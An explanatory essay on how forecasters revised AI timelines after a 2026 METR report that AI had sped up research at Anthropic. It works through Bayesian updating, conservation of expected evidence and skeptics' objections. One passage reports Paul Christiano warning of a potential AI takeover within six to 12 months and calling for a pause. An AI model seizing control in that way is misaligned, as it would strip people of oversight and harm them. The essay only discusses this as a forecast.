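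When something happens that a model considered very unlikely, the model becomes suspect. For example, someone might be 90% confident in a model that gives the speed-up a 4% chance, and think the chance is 30% if the model is wrong. Once the speed-up happens, the probability that the model is wrong rises from 10% to 45% (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036, and 0.03 is 45% of their sum). Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw in their model but came to no firm conclusion. They also made new forecasts. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028.

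A surprised forecaster could also have doubted the measurement. Suppose METR would report a result like this 60% of the time if AI had sped up progress that much and 10% of the time if it hadn't, a likelihood ratio of 6. Someone who had put the probability of that speedup at 4% should then raise it to 20%, and would still think METR was probably wrong. Someone who differed only in starting at 40% should rise to 80%. The AI Futures Project moved much further than the first person, so it must have considered the report stronger evidence than this or had other reasons to move. The choice of trend also matters, because several of the project's new forecasts extend a pace that Anthropic had kept up for only about a year.

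### Whether the news was predictable

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the report should have surprised few people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he made only minor updates, having already made major ones, and said anyone now making a major update must have made a mistake earlier.

The argument rests on a rule that also applied to the cruxes in the 2023 study: a person's current credence must equal the average of the credences they might hold after the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is. This is called conservation of expected evidence. If H is a claim and E is a possible observation, then

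P(H) = P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E)

Suppose that in October someone thought there was a 20% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also thought METR had a 70% chance of finding a large acceleration, which would raise their credence to 40%. These estimates are inconsistent, because even if any other finding would reduce their credence to zero, their expected credence after the result would be 0.7 × 40%, or 28%. If they stand by the 70% and the 40%, their credence should be at least 28% before METR reports anything.

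The direction of an update can still be predictable. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving this year should expect that credence to probably fall, because they think there is a 90% chance the year will end without AGI. The small chance of a large rise balances the likely small fall. A big update also isn't always a sign of error, since events that well-calibrated people consider 4% likely happen about one time in 25.

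Mowshowitz's charge requires evidence that people could have seen the result coming, and some existed. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures, though it attributed them to reasoning models rather than to AI doing research. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold speed-up alongside its Opus 5.5 model. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year.

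Some forecasters had seen the earlier evidence but discounted it. In a survey that spring, Anthropic's staff said that its Mythos model made them about four times as productive. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, was skeptical because programmers in an earlier study had greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Greenblatt estimated that the true figure was about 1.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and argued that a staff survey was little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. These were good reasons to discount the survey, but someone who believed the staff anyway would have raised their estimate in the spring and changed it less in November, like the expert who heard the rumor.

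Conservation of expected evidence doesn't show that the AI Futures Project made a mistake, because its model gave the result a low probability. If there was a mistake, it was giving too little weight to evidence that was already public. A run of revisions in the same direction is better evidence of such a mistake than one large revision. In January, Cotra raised a forecast of AI's time horizon somewhat above the long-run trend, in case progress had sped up, but by early March the forecast already felt "much too conservative" to her. The word "again" in the title of her essay about this suggests that her forecasts had been too low before.

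Mowshowitz was less confident than the people the report surprised, even though he had expected it. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. Someone at 45% has to raise their odds by only about a fifth to reach 50%. A gap that small may reflect how readily each side calls something likely.

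Mowshowitz also describes two other reactions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a potential AI takeover within six to 12 months and called for a pause. Dwarkesh Patel, who had stressed how slowly AI was becoming useful, now expects superintelligence by 2030. We can't apply the test to either of them without a probability for the same claim before and after the report. We also can't rank their confidence against the AI Futures Project's by comparing dates, because a takeover, superintelligence and an automated researcher are different events.

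### The skeptics' readings

Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but grew less comfortable with them over the next two weeks. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that "people are updating too quickly". METR studied the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this automation may come soon, but doubt that it will quickly lead to AI that beats experts at everything, because AI would still need data from other fields. Tadepalli writes that "METR doesn't have anything to say" about that step.

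Suppose the report raises two people's credence in a superhuman AI researcher by 2028 from 20% to 60%. One gives such a system an 80% chance of quickly leading to superintelligence, and the other gives it 10%. The first person's credence in superintelligence rises from 16% to 48%, and the second's from 2% to 6%. Their odds of superintelligence rise 4.8-fold and 3.1-fold, although they interpreted the report the same way and both multiplied their odds of a superhuman AI researcher by six. People can therefore update by different amounts on a distant claim because they disagree about what would cause it, even when the new evidence doesn't bear on that disagreement. Tadepalli's first objection is a disagreement of this kind.

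Tadepalli's second objection, to the report itself, is that Anthropic may have had more computing power for experiments, even though METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. In Cotra's simple model, quadrupling computing power for experiments beyond its usual growth would double the pace of discovery without any help from AI.

A November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, compares Anthropic with a different past case. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI coding agents with that, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. If AI research had sped up a second time, we would expect the leading models to be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024, but each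 company has had only one doubling. nostalgebraist writes that "something doesn't add up about this" and asks whether Anthropic simply got the benefits of reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

That explanation would make the acceleration about equally likely whether or not AI was doing much of the research, so the index alone would be weak evidence of self-improvement. METR agrees that other causes mattered in late 2025 but thinks AI is the main reason progress is still fast, so its reply might be in the redacted material.

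Todd and Narayanan also drew opposite conclusions from Anthropic's own data. Before METR's report, Anthropic had published a chart of how much of its research AI could do at different levels of automation. Soon after the report came out, Todd extended the chart's trends and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. Narayanan had looked at the same chart in September and seen no sign of an intelligence explosion. He argued that AI already writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they ship software only moderately faster. He expects AI to take over every task that people can specify and leave them the work in between, so "there will still be a human bottleneck." METR's finding is some evidence against his view if AI really did double Anthropic's pace. But Narayanan also thinks that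 true progress becomes clear only in retrospect, and the index measures benchmark scores.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) updated on these questions separately, moving strongly toward AI automating its own research soon but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterwards. An explosion requires a feedback loop in which better AI does more research work, more work adds up to more effective research, and more effective research produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than before. On the second step, the report is evidence against the view of some economists that a shortage of computing power will cancel out almost any gain in labor, though the shortage could still become serious later. This inference assumes that growth in computing power had not accelerated, which Tadepalli questions.

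Davidson updated only a little on the third step, but argues that people who doubt AI's role, including those who accept nostalgebraist's explanation, should update more. If extra research labor didn't cause the faster progress, each unit of research must be producing more progress than they had thought.
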